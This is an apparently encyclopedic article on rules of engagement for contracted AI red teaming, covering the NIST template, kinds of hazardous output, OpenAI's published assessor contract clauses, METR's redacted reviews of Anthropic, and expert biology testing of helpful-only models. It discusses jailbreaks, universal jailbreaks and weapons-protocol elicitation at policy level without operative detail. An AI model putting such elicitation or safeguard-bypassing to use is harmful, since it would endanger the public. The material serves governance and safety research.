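# Rules of engagement and the handling of dangerous outputs in contracted AI red teaming

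## What rules of engagement are, and which outputs count as hazardous

Red teaming means testing a system by acting as an adversary would, to find harmful capabilities or failing safeguards. AI developers do some of this with their own staff and the rest with contracted testers, who are people or organizations outside the company that probe its models under a signed agreement, paid or unpaid. Rules of engagement are the permissions and limits that the two sides agree on before a test. They cover what the testers may try, how they handle what they find, when they must stop and what they report. These rules are especially important in AI because a successful test can leave the tester with text that would do serious harm if it leaked.

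By the 1960s, the US military was using "red team" for the side that played the Soviet Union in its exercises, as Feffer, Sinha and colleagues recount in *Red-Teaming for Generative AI* (2024). Computer security borrowed the term, but few people in AI knew it when ChatGPT appeared in November 2022. Less than a year later, the hacker conference DEF CON hosted what was then the largest AI red-teaming exercise, according to *Red Teaming AI Red Teaming* (2025).

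The term "rules of engagement" also comes from the military, where it means the orders on when and how soldiers may use force. In computer security, the usual definition is the glossary entry *Rules of Engagement (ROE)* from the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the US agency behind much of the government's security guidance. It defines the rules as detailed guidelines and constraints, set before a security test, that authorize testers to take defined actions without asking again.

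### The NIST template

The definition goes back to NIST's *Technical Guide to Information Security Testing and Assessment* (Special Publication 800-115), which Scarfone, Souppaya and colleagues (2008) wrote to help organizations plan and run such tests. In the guide, an assessment plan covers scope, logistics, data handling and what to do in an emergency. Rules of engagement are a separate document that covers the same ground and also authorizes acts the organization normally forbids, such as breaking into its own systems. They therefore grant permission as well as set limits. An appendix to the guide has a seven-part template for them.

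The rules of engagement start with scope, where the two sides write down the test's purpose, boundaries, and risks. A later part lists the systems that testers may touch and those they may not (the "exclude list"). NIST gives the example of a payroll database too important to risk. If another company owns part of the network, it usually has to consent in writing too.

The methods section covers the kinds of testing and whether testers may create or change files on the target. The logistics section lists the authorized tools and the places to work from. Prohibitions should be unambiguous. Because a good test looks like a crime, two provisions help identify the testers. Testers who try to get into a building carry a signed form to show to police or guards. Testers who attack a network declare their machines' addresses in advance, so administrators can set the monitoring systems to ignore their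 traffic. An AI developer must likewise decide whether to ignore alarms from a tester's account that would get an ordinary user suspended.

The template has space to list whom to call in an incident and the criteria for halting the test. It also covers what the team does if its work damages the network or a real attacker appears during the test, and how testing resumes afterwards. NIST advises testers to stop work on the affected systems until the organization has dealt with the problem.

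Some of the firmest wording concerns data handling. Any security test produces a list of ways into a system, so NIST recommends encrypting the results, keeping them apart from everyday systems, and limiting access to people whose role requires it. Testers log each step so the organization can tell their actions from an intruder's. Once nobody needs the data, the storage media are wiped or destroyed. Some organizations end outside testers' access to all test data after the final report, in which case a member of the organization's own staff should check the erasure. The template ends with reporting duties and a signature page, which at least the test team leader and the organization's senior management should sign.

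### What changes when the target is a language model

Much of this carries over to AI red teaming. The AI Research Center's essay *Adversarial Evaluation Needs Rules of Engagement* attempts to adapt the template, and most of its additions concern identifying the system under test. The rules should name the exact model version, its system instructions, filters and memory, and any connected tools, because a result from one configuration may not hold for another.

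The harder change is that an AI red team can create the dangerous material it reports. In a network test, the flaw exists before the testers arrive, and their report is dangerous mainly to one organization, until it fixes the flaw. When a tester gets a model to write a working protocol for a weapon, anyone who copies that new text has the whole protocol, and fixing the model afterwards does not remove the copies.

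AI models are also harder to fix than ordinary software. *From Firewalls to Frontiers* (Sinha, Grimes and colleagues, 2025) points out that a small code change often closes a software hole, while many of the best-known weaknesses of AI systems have no known remedy. Its example is the adversarial image, which someone has altered so that an image classifier mislabels it. Researchers have studied this problem for over a decade and made little progress. Even when a fix exists, it may not reach everyone who needs it. Researchers who found a way to extract a model's training data told OpenAI, which patched the weakness, but Google later released models with the same one. Better coordination might have prevented this. People who find a software flaw usually keep it private for a grace period and then publish, which assumes that somebody can fix the flaw in that time. For flaws that nobody can patch,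 the paper suggests longer timelines and coordination among more parties.

They also argue that AI red teams should adopt formal rules of engagement from computer security, and they have some evidence that AI red teams lack them. None of the 99 papers on AI red teaming that an earlier review had collected reported a pre-engagement stage, when the host and testers settle the rules. But companies rarely publish what they sign with testers, so the practice may have been more orderly than the papers suggest.

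Stopping conditions also need rethinking, because a network test halts when something breaks, but a model keeps running normally after it produces a dangerous answer. According to the AI Research Center's essay, one of the things to settle in advance is whether testers may keep exploring a severe finding once they have confirmed it or must preserve the evidence and wait. *Evaluating Human-AI Safety* (2026) reports that exercises today end as soon as harmful content appears. This limits how much dangerous text the test produces, but nobody learns whether a user could have acted on the answer, or how much it added to what a motivated person could find with a search engine.

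### Four kinds of hazardous output

A hazardous output is model output that could itself help someone cause serious harm, or that is illegal to create or possess. An information hazard is a risk that arises from the spread of true information. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) uses the term for information that may be harmful to share. The two categories overlap but are not the same. A confident but wrong recipe for a nerve agent is not much of an information hazard, though it may take a chemist to recognize the error. An illegal image is a hazardous output even if nobody learns anything from it.

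**Weapons-relevant instructions** are the clearest information hazard. No vendor can patch a pathogen, so the knowledge stays dangerous for as long as the method works. Only specialists can tell a sound protocol from a merely plausible one, so grading requires showing them the instructions. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* notes that researchers who study AI help with weapons development, or publish the results, risk breaching national security laws or the conventions on biological and chemical weapons. They often use proxy tasks instead, which are harmless procedures that call for similar skill, such as making a pharmaceutical or growing low-risk bacteria. The natural rules for this kind of output are to elicit little of it, show it to few people and publish conclusions without the text.

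**Working attacks on software** lose much of their danger once the software's maker has shipped a fix and users have installed it. To allow time for this, computer security researchers use coordinated vulnerability disclosure, in which the finder tells the maker privately and publishes later. In an AI test, the maker of the vulnerable software may be a third company that has signed no agreement and does not know the test is happening. In that case, the rules have to specify who tells the maker and how soon.

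**Material that is illegal to possess** falls outside what a developer can authorize. The main example is sexual abuse imagery of children. A developer can waive its own usage policy for a tester but not a criminal statute, so a signed agreement does not protect anyone from prosecution. Careful record-keeping, which is good practice under the NIST template, could itself be the offense. The safe course is never to produce the material, so secure storage is hardly an issue, and testers have to look for indirect evidence of what a model can do.

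**Methods that defeat a safeguard**, usually called jailbreaks, may look harmless but are dangerous because of what they let a user get from the model. The danger is greater with a universal jailbreak, a single prompt or method that gets a model to answer a whole set of forbidden questions. The developer needs the exact wording to build a defense, so destroying it early, as would be sensible for a weapons protocol, would defeat the purpose of the test. Red teamers should instead keep the method, pass it to the people who can act on it, and delay publication. Other developers may need it too. Research on measuring capability calls for similar caution. *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2025) treats some testing for dangerous capabilities as an area of mutual interest, but adds that techniques for drawing *more* dangerous capabilities out of a system could be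 sensitive to share.

A single transcript can contain both a tester's jailbreak and a weapons protocol produced by the model, yet anyone checking the test would want to see all of it. *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2026) lists three ways for companies to ease this conflict between security and verification: cutting sensitive passages that the result does not depend on, giving high-risk reports only to evaluators with strong security, and using non-disclosure agreements. Under all three, the public has to take part of the finding on trust.

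### What the early accounts said, and what followed

In OpenAI's November 2024 white paper on its own practice, *OpenAI's Approach to External Red Teaming for AI Models and Systems*, Ahmad, Agarwal and colleagues acknowledge that red teaming can itself create information hazards. For example, exposing a jailbreak that is not yet widely known could speed up misuse. The remedies they name are control of information, strict access protocols and responsible disclosure. The passage is only three sentences long and does not cover who may read an output or how long anyone may keep it, details that belong in contracts.

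Another part of the white paper gives a reason to want such rules. Testers document their findings, often as pairs of prompt and output with a risk rating, and OpenAI reuses testers' prompts as seeds for automated tests of later models. Some of what a tester produces therefore stays in use at the company long after the original test.

Ahmad and colleagues say a little more about harm to the testers themselves. Testers have to think like adversaries and spend time with harmful content, which can lower their productivity or harm them psychologically. Ahmad and colleagues consider this especially worrying for members of marginalized groups, and they call for mental health resources, fair pay and informed consent.

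Red teaming was already a matter of policy when Feffer and colleagues studied the field from outside earlier in 2024. A 2023 US executive order had mentioned it eight times. The researchers examined six publicly reported exercises, most by AI companies, and surveyed 104 research papers. Goals, team members, model access and reporting varied widely. Crowdworkers and conference visitors got roughly 30 to 50 minutes per task, while two of the exercises reportedly involved six or seven months of testing before release. Testers short of time tended to return to the risks that were easiest to trigger.

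Disclosure followed no standard either. Three of the six exercises led to published examples of harmful output, and one of those three to a full dataset of 38,961 attacks. One company withheld specifics about national security as too sensitive. Feffer and colleagues concluded that presenting red teaming as a cure for every risk verges on "security theater", though they also found that in all six cases it had exposed harmful behavior that more systematic methods seemed to miss. They listed questions for organizers, including who will see the reports and why any details stay secret.

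Both accounts predate most of the arrangements that developers use today. In *Lessons From Red Teaming 100 Generative AI Products* (2025), Microsoft's red team still reported many open questions about how to run such operations, even after testing more than 100 products. The largest review so far, *On the Framing Effect of AI Red-Teaming Instructions* (Feffer, Qian and colleagues, 2026), covers 228 exercises and methods, 38 of them manual and 190 automated. Their instructions differed along thirteen dimensions, one of which is close to rules of engagement in the narrow sense. It ranged from explicit boundaries and forbidden actions to explicit orders to disregard ethics. Of the manual exercises classified on this dimension, sixteen left the testers' methods unrestricted and four restricted them.

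The same team then measured how much the wording matters by varying the written instructions while keeping the attacking model and its method fixed. They ran 22,500 attacks on five models. Changing the type of harm named in the instructions shifted the odds of a successful attack by a factor of about 1.24 on average, compared with about 1.31 for changing the model under attack. The attacker was an AI model, so the figures may not hold for human testers, but they give some reason to consider the instructions when interpreting a test that found no problems.

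Feffer and colleagues provide a small example of researchers writing their own rules of engagement. Some of the attacks produced actionable harmful text. The researchers published only enough to show that the technical detail was there, stopping before the operative steps, and made the raw outputs available only on request to researchers and to safety teams at the affected developers. They had also asked several companies for permission to test closed models, and when they got no reply, they did not test those models, which narrowed what they could study. Some harm had already happened by the time they wrote up the results, because reviewing the outputs meant reading accounts of murder, abuse and self-harm.

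Arrangements between developers and contracted testers have to settle the same matters in advance, and five questions make them comparable:

- Who authorizes the test, and does that person or body have the power to permit it?
- What may the testers elicit, and at what point must they stop or switch to a proxy?
- Where do the outputs go, who can read them, and when does someone destroy them?
- What happens to the tester's account when the developer's abuse detection notices it?
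- What may the testers publish, after what delay, and who can refuse?

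## What outside assessors sign: OpenAI's published contract terms

When AI developers let outsiders examine unreleased models or internal data, they usually do so under one-off contracts whose terms the public rarely sees, according to *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026). In November 2025, however, OpenAI published three excerpts from the agreements its outside assessors sign. They are in the appendix to *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025), a blog post about the organizations and experts that assess OpenAI's models before release.

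OpenAI distinguishes these assessments from red teaming, a term it reserves for stress-testing particular safeguards, but much of the work is red teaming in the broader sense. Before GPT-5 came out in 2025, outside groups tested it for deception, ability to help plan laboratory work, and skill at cyberattacks. The groups working on biology and cybersecurity had versions both with and without safety mitigations. Such testers can easily end up holding dangerous text, and the contract excerpts are the best public evidence of what they are allowed to do with it.

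### The clauses

Under the publication clause, the assessor (the "Supplier") may use what it produces (the "Supplier Work Product") non-commercially for research, academic publication and teaching, but may not reveal OpenAI's confidential information without written permission. The assessor must also get OpenAI's written approval of the text before publishing it or disclosing it to anyone. The excerpt sets no deadline for OpenAI's reply and lists no acceptable grounds for refusal. In the body of the post, OpenAI describes the review as a check on confidentiality and factual accuracy, which is narrower than what the clause allows.

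The confidentiality clause covers anything the assessor learns on the job about OpenAI's business, technology or research. It also covers the assessor's own work product and the terms of the agreement, so an assessor who signed it could not have published these excerpts. It exempts information that is already public, that the assessor can show they already had, or that they received from someone free to share it. The assessor must keep everything else strictly confidential, use it only for the job and set up procedures to minimize leaks. The excerpt leaves the choice of procedures to the assessor, whereas NIST's guide to security testing specifies them.

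The publication clause extends confidentiality to OpenAI's "Non-Public Models" and their outputs. A model is non-public if OpenAI has not released it to the general public by the assessor's proposed publication date, regardless of its status on the day of the test. The definition applies separately to each version and snapshot (a saved copy of a model at one point in its development).

OpenAI does not explain why its definition includes outputs, but some reasons are easy to guess. Outputs reveal what an unannounced product can do, and a competitor could train its own model on them. An early snapshot may also behave differently from the released model, so examples from it could mislead. The definition also has the useful side effect of covering helpful-only models, which are trained to answer any request and which OpenAI has lent to biology experts. Developers have little reason ever to release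 such models, so their outputs, which may be the most dangerous, stay within the definition.

The expiry clause ends the duty of confidentiality two years after the information is disclosed, but trade secrets stay confidential for as long as they remain trade secrets. Broadly, a trade secret is information that has commercial value because competitors lack it and that its owner takes reasonable steps to protect. The same clause lets researchers include in non-commercial publications anything OpenAI has approved in writing and results from versions OpenAI has made generally available. It expressly excludes results from unreleased versions. It also permits disclosures required by law or court order, if the assessor tries to limit them and lets OpenAI take part in the proceedings.

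The expiry clause uses the terms "Receiving Party" and "Researcher", while the other two clauses use "Supplier", so it probably comes from a different agreement. Some assessors may therefore have a two-year limit and others none. OpenAI calls the excerpts illustrative and does not say which kind of assessor signs which terms.

According to the body of the post, OpenAI offers all its outside assessors compensation in money, free use of its models, or both, and some decline it. No payment depends on the results. This rules out a bonus for a clean report, but an assessor that hopes to work on the next model still has a reason to stay on good terms with the company. Brundage and colleagues would go further and have auditors disclose their financial relationships. They also want standard terms of engagement, so that companies cannot shop around for a lenient auditor, and new payment models that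 make auditors less dependent on the companies they audit. METR, a nonprofit in Berkeley, California, that evaluates the most advanced AI models, has avoided most of the problem by accepting no funding from AI companies, though it does use a significant amount of free model access.

### Dangerous outputs have no rule of their own

All three clauses protect OpenAI's information. They treat a harmless output and instructions for making a nerve agent the same way if both come from the same unreleased snapshot, which in some situations gives too little protection. The excerpts set no rules on where a tester stores a hazardous output, how many people may read it or when someone must delete it. The restrictions also loosen once OpenAI releases the model, even though the output is as dangerous as before.

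In other situations the clauses may be too strict. Suppose a tester gets an unreleased model to find a serious flaw in another company's software. The finding is an output of a Non-Public Model, so the tester needs OpenAI's permission to warn that company. The tester would also need permission to warn a rival AI company about a jailbreak that works on its chatbot too. OpenAI would presumably agree in most cases, and other parts of the contracts may already deal with them. But a rule written for hazardous outputs would specify who has to warn whom, and how quickly.

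Other published terms are no more specific. In 2023 OpenAI invited individual experts to join its Red Teaming Network, a pool of people it could ask to test models in fields such as chemistry, biology, cybersecurity and child safety. Members work under non-disclosure agreements. OpenAI warned in its call for applicants that projects may stay confidential "for an indefinite period", whereas the expiry clause generally sets a two-year limit. Members remain free to publish their other research, and OpenAI pays them for their time, which might be as little as five to ten hours a year. OpenAI also says in the call that it has published many red-teaming findings in blog posts and in its system cards, the reports that accompany new models. Findings from the network can therefore become public, but OpenAI chooses which ones and writes the published accounts itself. The call has no instructions for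 storing or destroying dangerous outputs.

The bounty programs that pay outsiders to break biological safeguards also use non-disclosure agreements. Developers keep most of their contracts private. Some of these may well contain separate rules for hazardous text, but outsiders cannot check.

### One dangerous answer on three dates

To see how the clauses work together, suppose that on March 1, 2026, a tester at an evaluation company gets a dangerous answer, such as a usable weapons protocol, from snapshot A of an unreleased OpenAI model. On June 1, OpenAI releases a different version, B, and it never releases A.

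| Date | Keep the answer? | Show it to a colleague? | Publish it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| March 1, 2026: snapshot A gives the answer | Yes, in strict confidence and only for the job | Probably, if the colleague works on the same project at the same company. Nobody outside without OpenAI's permission | Only with OpenAI's written approval |
| June 1, 2026: OpenAI releases version B | As before | As before | As before, because A is still non-public |
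| March 1, 2028: two years after the test | Yes. With the expiry clause, the duty of confidentiality ends unless the answer is a trade secret | Yes, on the same condition | Yes, on the same condition, unless the contract also requires OpenAI's approval of publications |

The entry about colleagues is uncertain because the confidentiality clause forbids disclosure "to others" and the excerpt does not define "others". A tester's colleagues presumably don't count as "others" if the evaluation company signed the agreement, but they might if the tester signed as an individual.

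On June 1 the tester can put the same prompt to version B. If B refuses, the tester can publish that result, but only OpenAI can release the worrying finding about A. Unless it does, the public won't learn that the dangerous ability existed a few months earlier, or that B's safety here may depend on a late fix. If B gives the same answer, a researcher with the expiry clause may include it in a non-commercial paper without asking OpenAI, since it comes from a generally available version. The contract thus gives the tester the most freedom when the dangerous text comes from a model that millions of people can use. This makes some sense because anyone else might obtain the same text, but a published copy saves the next person from having to find the prompt.

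The last row may be the strangest. A protocol for making a pathogen has no obvious commercial value to OpenAI, so it is hard to see how it could be a trade secret. The contractual duty to keep the protocol confidential might therefore lapse in March 2028, while the details of how OpenAI trained the model stay protected for decades. Two years is a sensible limit for commercial information, which goes out of date as new models come out, but the protocol would still work after that. Weapons laws and the tester's own conscience would still apply, but neither depends on the contract.

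### Zero data retention

OpenAI also gave GPT-5 testers what it calls zero data retention "where needed". Under this arrangement, the developer does not store a tester's prompts or the model's outputs. OpenAI does not say which assessors needed it or why.

When a developer does not keep the questions and answers from a test, the tester usually benefits most. Test questions are only useful while the model has not seen them. If the developer kept them and they ended up in training data, the next model could score well by memorizing the answers. One of the tests outsiders ran on GPT-5 was the Virology Capabilities Test from the nonprofit SecureBio. A leak of its questions would undermine the test and could release sensitive information about hazardous biology. An expert's prompts may also give away unpublished knowledge. The public benefits too, because there is one fewer copy of any dangerous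 answer.

The tester's own copy is untouched. It may become the only full record of what happened, and its safety would then depend entirely on the tester's computers. METR (2026) disclosed two security incidents of its own that illustrate the risk. In March 2026, attackers stole a key that gave access to publicly available models and ran up a substantial bill. In May, others systematically probed METR's systems and tried without success to reach internal data through an entry point that METR had exposed by mistake. METR believes that no sensitive information leaked in either incident, but it treated both as near misses and spent more on security.

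The developer has good reasons to monitor testers. *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations* raises the extreme case of a malicious evaluator who uses a helpful-only model to prepare a real cyberattack. Its proposed remedies include audit trails that record who connected to a server and what they did there. A complete trail would include the prompts and answers, which the developer may not keep under zero data retention. The developer also cannot look up a successful jailbreak afterwards and has to wait for the tester to hand it over.

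The developer could keep some oversight without saving every exchange. It could record when a tester connects and how much text passes through, but not the text. An automated filter could inspect exchanges as they happen and save only those it flags, though in this kind of work it might flag nearly all of them. Or the tester could keep the full log and promise to produce it if something goes wrong, much as NIST advises security testers to log each step. Each option gives up some oversight. Volume and timing are poor evidence of intent because a diligent tester and a patient thief may have similar usage patterns, and a log kept by the tester is of little use if the tester is dishonest. OpenAI mentions strict security controls on sensitive access but does not describe how it balances them against zero data retention.

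### Who decides what the public reads

OpenAI lists three outside reports that were published after it reviewed them for confidentiality and accuracy. One is METR's 2025 report on GPT-5, and the others are by the evaluation companies Apollo Research and Irregular. Their publication shows that OpenAI does approve some outside work, but the list does not show what OpenAI asked the assessors to change or whether it ever blocked a report. Reviewing for accuracy is useful because an outsider can easily misread an unfamiliar system, but OpenAI can also withhold its approval to keep an unwelcome finding from being published. Brundage and colleagues propose giving companies a structured chance to correct factual errors while protecting the auditors' conclusions from undue influence.

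The process is clearer in METR's more recent work with Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, because METR now attaches a statement on redactions to its reports. METR mostly reviewed Anthropic's own risk assessments, which is not red teaming in the usual sense, so the secrets at stake were company records rather than weapons recipes. But the parties had to settle the same question of who controls publication.

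The early reviews went fairly smoothly. In March 2026, METR (2026) reviewed Anthropic's report on the risk of sabotage by its model Claude Opus 4.6. Anthropic let METR read five passages removed from the public version and answered more than two dozen questions. In a later review of another Anthropic report, *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section*, METR's evaluators tried to mark each place where non-public evidence had shaped their conclusions. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) covered Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI together. According to its redaction statement, the companies withheld nothing else important to the conclusions, except where the report notes otherwise.

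In October, Anthropic held stronger formal powers over an outside review but did not use them. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) disclosed in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* that the company could veto their review or redact any part of it. The reviewers made small changes after hearing from Anthropic, mostly to wording, but did not change their conclusions. This tested the arrangement because the review was critical. METR agreed that the risk was probably low but found Anthropic's report far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment, meaning that a model pursues aims its developer did not intend.

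By then Anthropic had announced in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) that it had begun to give a METR team access similar to an employee's, and that METR would publish its results. Anthropic said it could not publish everything itself because some information could help malicious actors and some, such as details of computing power and training, is commercially sensitive. Instead, it would let outside evaluators see the information and report evidence and reasoned conclusions.

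The hardest case so far came three weeks later. METR had studied whether AI was speeding up Anthropic's own research, and most of the team concluded that the company was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as before. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that Anthropic provided METR with test scores for unreleased models, internal training metrics and interviews with researchers between August 12 and October 29. METR did not request or receive access to the models themselves. It had sole control of its methods and conclusions, while Anthropic could redact any non-public information.

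Anthropic used that right heavily. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) reports that METR could share its main conclusions freely, but that Anthropic had redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative. METR had the right to disclose this and to say whether its findings depended significantly on the redacted evidence. It published a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss. Some redactions were hard to describe without revealing the redacted information.

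Anthropic told METR that the redactions were meant to remove confidential information that could speed up other developers. According to an Associated Press report recounted by Brinsa, Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish conceded that the redactions made METR's work harder to check, but argued that the details were commercially sensitive and could show other laboratories how to go faster. Withholding such details could both protect a company's profits and avoid speeding up a race towards dangerous systems. Outsiders cannot tell which of these reasons lies behind a particular redaction.

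METR recorded the explanation without endorsing it, and acknowledged that readers had to rely on its judgment "much more than would be ideal". Brinsa gives an example of how much the private material can matter. In August, Anthropic told the public that AI had not yet doubled the speed of its research. In the private version of the same report, its central estimate was just below double, and it said the true figure might plausibly be higher. METR calculated a value of 1.97 from one of the indicators in the private report. The public statement was correct on that figure, but "roughly double" would have told readers more. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), published the same day as the larger assessment, METR agreed that the catastrophic risk from the mid-July models had been low. But it thought Anthropic might already have crossed its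 own early-warning threshold, a criticism that only someone who had seen the private material was well placed to make.

Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR but was writing in a personal capacity, had set out the general objection in September in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* (Cotra, 2026). Cotra argued that nobody can develop safety standards while everyone has to rely on opaque judgment. The science of how AI might escape human control is young, companies do not make standardized claims that an outsider could verify, and there are no settled methods for measuring the danger. This makes secrecy more harmful than it is in financial auditing, where an investor can accept an auditor's opinion without seeing the ledgers because established rules govern how the auditor reached it. No such rules govern an evaluator's opinion about AI risk, so other experts need the evidence to argue about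 the method.

Mowshowitz (2026), an AI commentator, was more forgiving in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*. He would have preferred fewer redactions but accepted them as a condition of getting a report at all, and he suggested that Congress subpoena the full version. In Brundage and colleagues' more routine version of this idea, the public reads a summary or a redacted report, while the company's board, its executives and in some cases regulators receive the whole text. This seems clearly right for hazardous outputs, since the public needs to know that a model wrote a working weapons protocol but doesn't need the protocol itself. The compromise is less comfortable when the redacted evidence bears on whether the company should slow down, because the public and rival developers also have a stake in that question.

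### Proposals for secure access

Two papers from 2026 propose ways to make such arrangements less improvised. *Expanding External Access* sorts access into three levels. At the lowest, evaluators can query a model and read its answers but see little else. At the middle level, they also see some of its internal workings and more documentation. At the highest, they have the full model and comprehensive information about its development. The paper recommends the lowest level for minor updates and the higher ones for large jumps in capability. Deeper access and more time both make evaluators less likely to miss a dangerous ability. Apollo Research and the UK's AI Security Institute had less than a week to evaluate Claude Sonnet 4.5.

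Each step up in access also gives the evaluator more to leak. Someone who can retrain a model and examine its safety filters will learn where the filters are weak. Evaluators who work for several companies might unintentionally carry know-how from one to another. The paper borrows its remedies from other industries. Evaluators could get accounts that expire automatically, see only what their role requires and read the most sensitive documents in a supervised room. Non-disclosure agreements and rules of engagement would add legal protection. Evaluators could also test a model inside a secure enclave, a protected computing environment that prevents them from copying the model. According to the paper, such tools still need to become more efficient and easier to operate.

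Hurel, Glantz and Cuthbert (2026), in *Developing a Framework for Secure Third-Party Access to Frontier AI*, adopt the same three levels and concentrate on what could go wrong. They wrote for the Royal United Services Institute (RUSI), a British defense think tank, after three workshops with evaluators, security specialists, policy experts and staff of AI companies. Their list of risks has seven entries:

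- theft of the model
- reconstruction of its capabilities
- manipulation of the model
- jailbreaks and other ways around its safeguards
- accidental exposure of information
- compromised credentials, such as METR's stolen key
- access that persists when it should have ended

The RUSI paper lists weaponization separately, as a possible result of the other risks. It then rates how serious each risk is for six types of access, from simple queries to control of the computing infrastructure, and matches the risks with technical, procedural and contractual controls. It names the developer, the evaluator or both as responsible for each control.

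Google supported the project, and the list reflects a developer's worries more than a tester's. Most entries concern the model as a valuable asset. A dangerous answer in a tester's files would fall under the entry on accidental exposure, alongside ordinary trade secrets. Still, several principles that Hurel and colleagues take from computer security would fill the gaps in OpenAI's excerpts. Data minimization would mean saving only as much of a hazardous answer as an expert needs to grade it. Need-to-know would determine which colleagues may read it. If time limits applied to the answer as well as to the tester's account, the tester would have to delete the answer on a set date instead of being released from the duty to protect it.

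The paper calls on developers and evaluators to agree on common terms for access, adopt shared security practices and revise both as threats change. The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI adds some pressure, because companies that sign it commit to giving independent evaluators sufficient access, information and time. Nobody has settled what "sufficient" means, however. To keep access secure, someone at the developer also has to issue the accounts, supervise the visits and read the audit trails. *Expanding External Access* suggests a dedicated liaison for each evaluation, and standard protocols so that the two sides spend less of a short testing period negotiating terms.

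## Expert testing for biological weapons capability

Confidentiality terms matter most in biology, because the direct way to find out whether a model could help someone make a biological weapon is to ask it to. Only specialists can grade the answer, so the developer has to give biologists a helpful-only model and let them read what it writes. OpenAI did this in 2025 for GPT-5 and for ChatGPT Agent, a version of ChatGPT that browses the web and carries out tasks on a computer. OpenAI published very little about what happened to the text afterward, though it published a fair amount about the results.

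The test results help determine which safeguards a model needs. OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, its policy on severe risks, requires stronger protections for a model rated "High", meaning that it could meaningfully help a novice cause severe biological harm. The system card for ChatGPT Agent says OpenAI rated the model High without definitive evidence that it had crossed the threshold, because earlier models were already close and each new one had been a little better than the last. NTI's *Risky Business*, an analysis from a nonprofit that works on nuclear and biological threats, calls the rating a significant step. OpenAI rated GPT-5 High soon afterwards, for similar reasons.

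### Seven experts and a model that does not refuse

For ChatGPT Agent, OpenAI invited seven experts with professional and academic backgrounds in biosafety and biosecurity. Each spent three to five hours testing a helpful-only version of the model. According to OpenAI's November 2025 post on outside testing, they worked through their own scenarios from beginning to end. They then completed a survey on how well the model had done, how it compared with other models and resources, and how much it would help an expert like themselves or a novice.

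The model performed at about the level of a specialist on questions that needed no tools, such as finding and troubleshooting laboratory procedures. It did worse when it had to operate software, which OpenAI thinks may be due to incomplete responses and technical glitches. On average, the experts rated its success on the tasks they tried at about 7.7 on a scale of 1 to 10. They expected it to help graduate students and researchers from other disciplines most, because these people already have laboratory experience and could do days of research in minutes. An undergraduate who knew some biology would still need practical skills and judgment. The model also got details wrong in ways that could lead a semi-experienced person to waste months of work and thousands of dollars. The experts therefore thought the real threat was a resourceful novice who was willing to persist.

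The figure of 7.7 is hard to interpret because each member of the panel chose different tasks, and an expert with easy scenarios would report a higher score than one with hard ones. In OpenAI's *GPT‑5 bio bug bounty* (2025), by contrast, every entrant faces the same ten questions. The card does not give the number of tasks or the spread of the scores, and no one attempted the panel's tasks without the model. The estimates of novice uplift (the improvement over what a novice could do with existing resources) are also weak because an expert reading a procedure may fill in missing steps without noticing that a novice could not.

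A helpful-only model, which is trained not to refuse requests, may be worse at biology than the model it comes from. OpenAI's *GPT-5 System Card* (2025) includes scores from SecureBio, a biosecurity nonprofit, on a test of practical knowledge about dangerous human pathogens. GPT-5 scored 53.7% and its helpful-only version scored 42.9%. OpenAI's earlier model o3 scored 58.3% and its helpful-only version scored 46.0%. The training that removes refusals may not be the whole cause, because the gap was small or absent on some other tests and the two GPT-5 snapshots were about two weeks apart. Still, an expert who finds that a helpful-only model falls short may be underestimating what someone could get by jailbreaking the ordinary model.

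In an earlier study of GPT-4, OpenAI recruited biology experts and students. Half could use the internet and other non-AI sources, and the other half had GPT-4 as well. Outside biosecurity experts helped design the tasks, give safety training and grade the answers. In its *Response to NIST Executive Order on AI* (2024), OpenAI reported at most a mild uplift, too small to be conclusive. It acknowledged that nobody yet knew how much extra access to information would make an attack significantly more likely. It also warned that such trials are expensive, mostly because of security and the number of participants and hours they need.

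For its next generation of models, OpenAI had a panel of six biologists spend a week answering long questions with help from o1. All six said it sped up their searches, and two said it helped significantly in finding information they would not have found online. A panel like this is quicker to organize than a controlled trial, but it mostly measures whether experts find a model useful.

OpenAI wrote in November 2025 that the system cards for ChatGPT Agent and GPT-5 had reported an expert panel. But the GPT-5 card does not list one among its biological evaluations and gives no panel size, hours or score. Its most detailed outside biology results come from SecureBio.

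### Other tests of the same models

The panel was one of several tests of ChatGPT Agent. Signature Science, which does national security work in the life sciences, examined whether the model could help design new biological threats. Its experts wrote scenarios and rated the conversations against OpenAI's risk thresholds. They rated none as "Critical", the level above High. The model could summarize published work but added nothing significant to existing resources.

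Eight members of SecureBio's AI team also used the helpful-only version. They found it roughly as capable as o3, but better at tasks that required gathering and comparing many sources. Two of the organization's virologists, with six and ten years of laboratory experience, spent about ten hours probing its knowledge and where that knowledge became hazardous.

ChatGPT Agent seems to have changed partway through testing. It began to answer after one short step of reasoning, without its usual long series of searches and actions, and it scored below o3 on two of SecureBio's tests. If the rules of engagement had fixed the exact version under test, SecureBio might have had grounds to ask for a repeat.

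OpenAI also tested novices directly. The participants were red teamers without a biosafety background and, in a second wave, contractors trained in other sciences or engineering. Each took two 60-minute quizzes on biological agents, one with search engines and other ordinary resources and one with ChatGPT Agent available. On the first agent, people averaged 44.7% without the model and 50.5% with it. On the second, they averaged 37.8% without it and 36.9% with it.

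OpenAI concluded that the model did not have a large effect, which it defined as a difference of at least 0.6 standard deviations. A smaller benefit could have gone undetected. The participants used a pre-release version of the ordinary product, so the quizzes measured how much help a novice could get with the safeguards in place, whereas the seven experts had measured the model's underlying ability.

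### What happens to a dangerous answer

When one of the seven experts puts a scenario to the helpful-only model, the answer may be both correct and dangerous. OpenAI has authorized the question by inviting the expert, under a non-disclosure agreement and security measures that it does not list.

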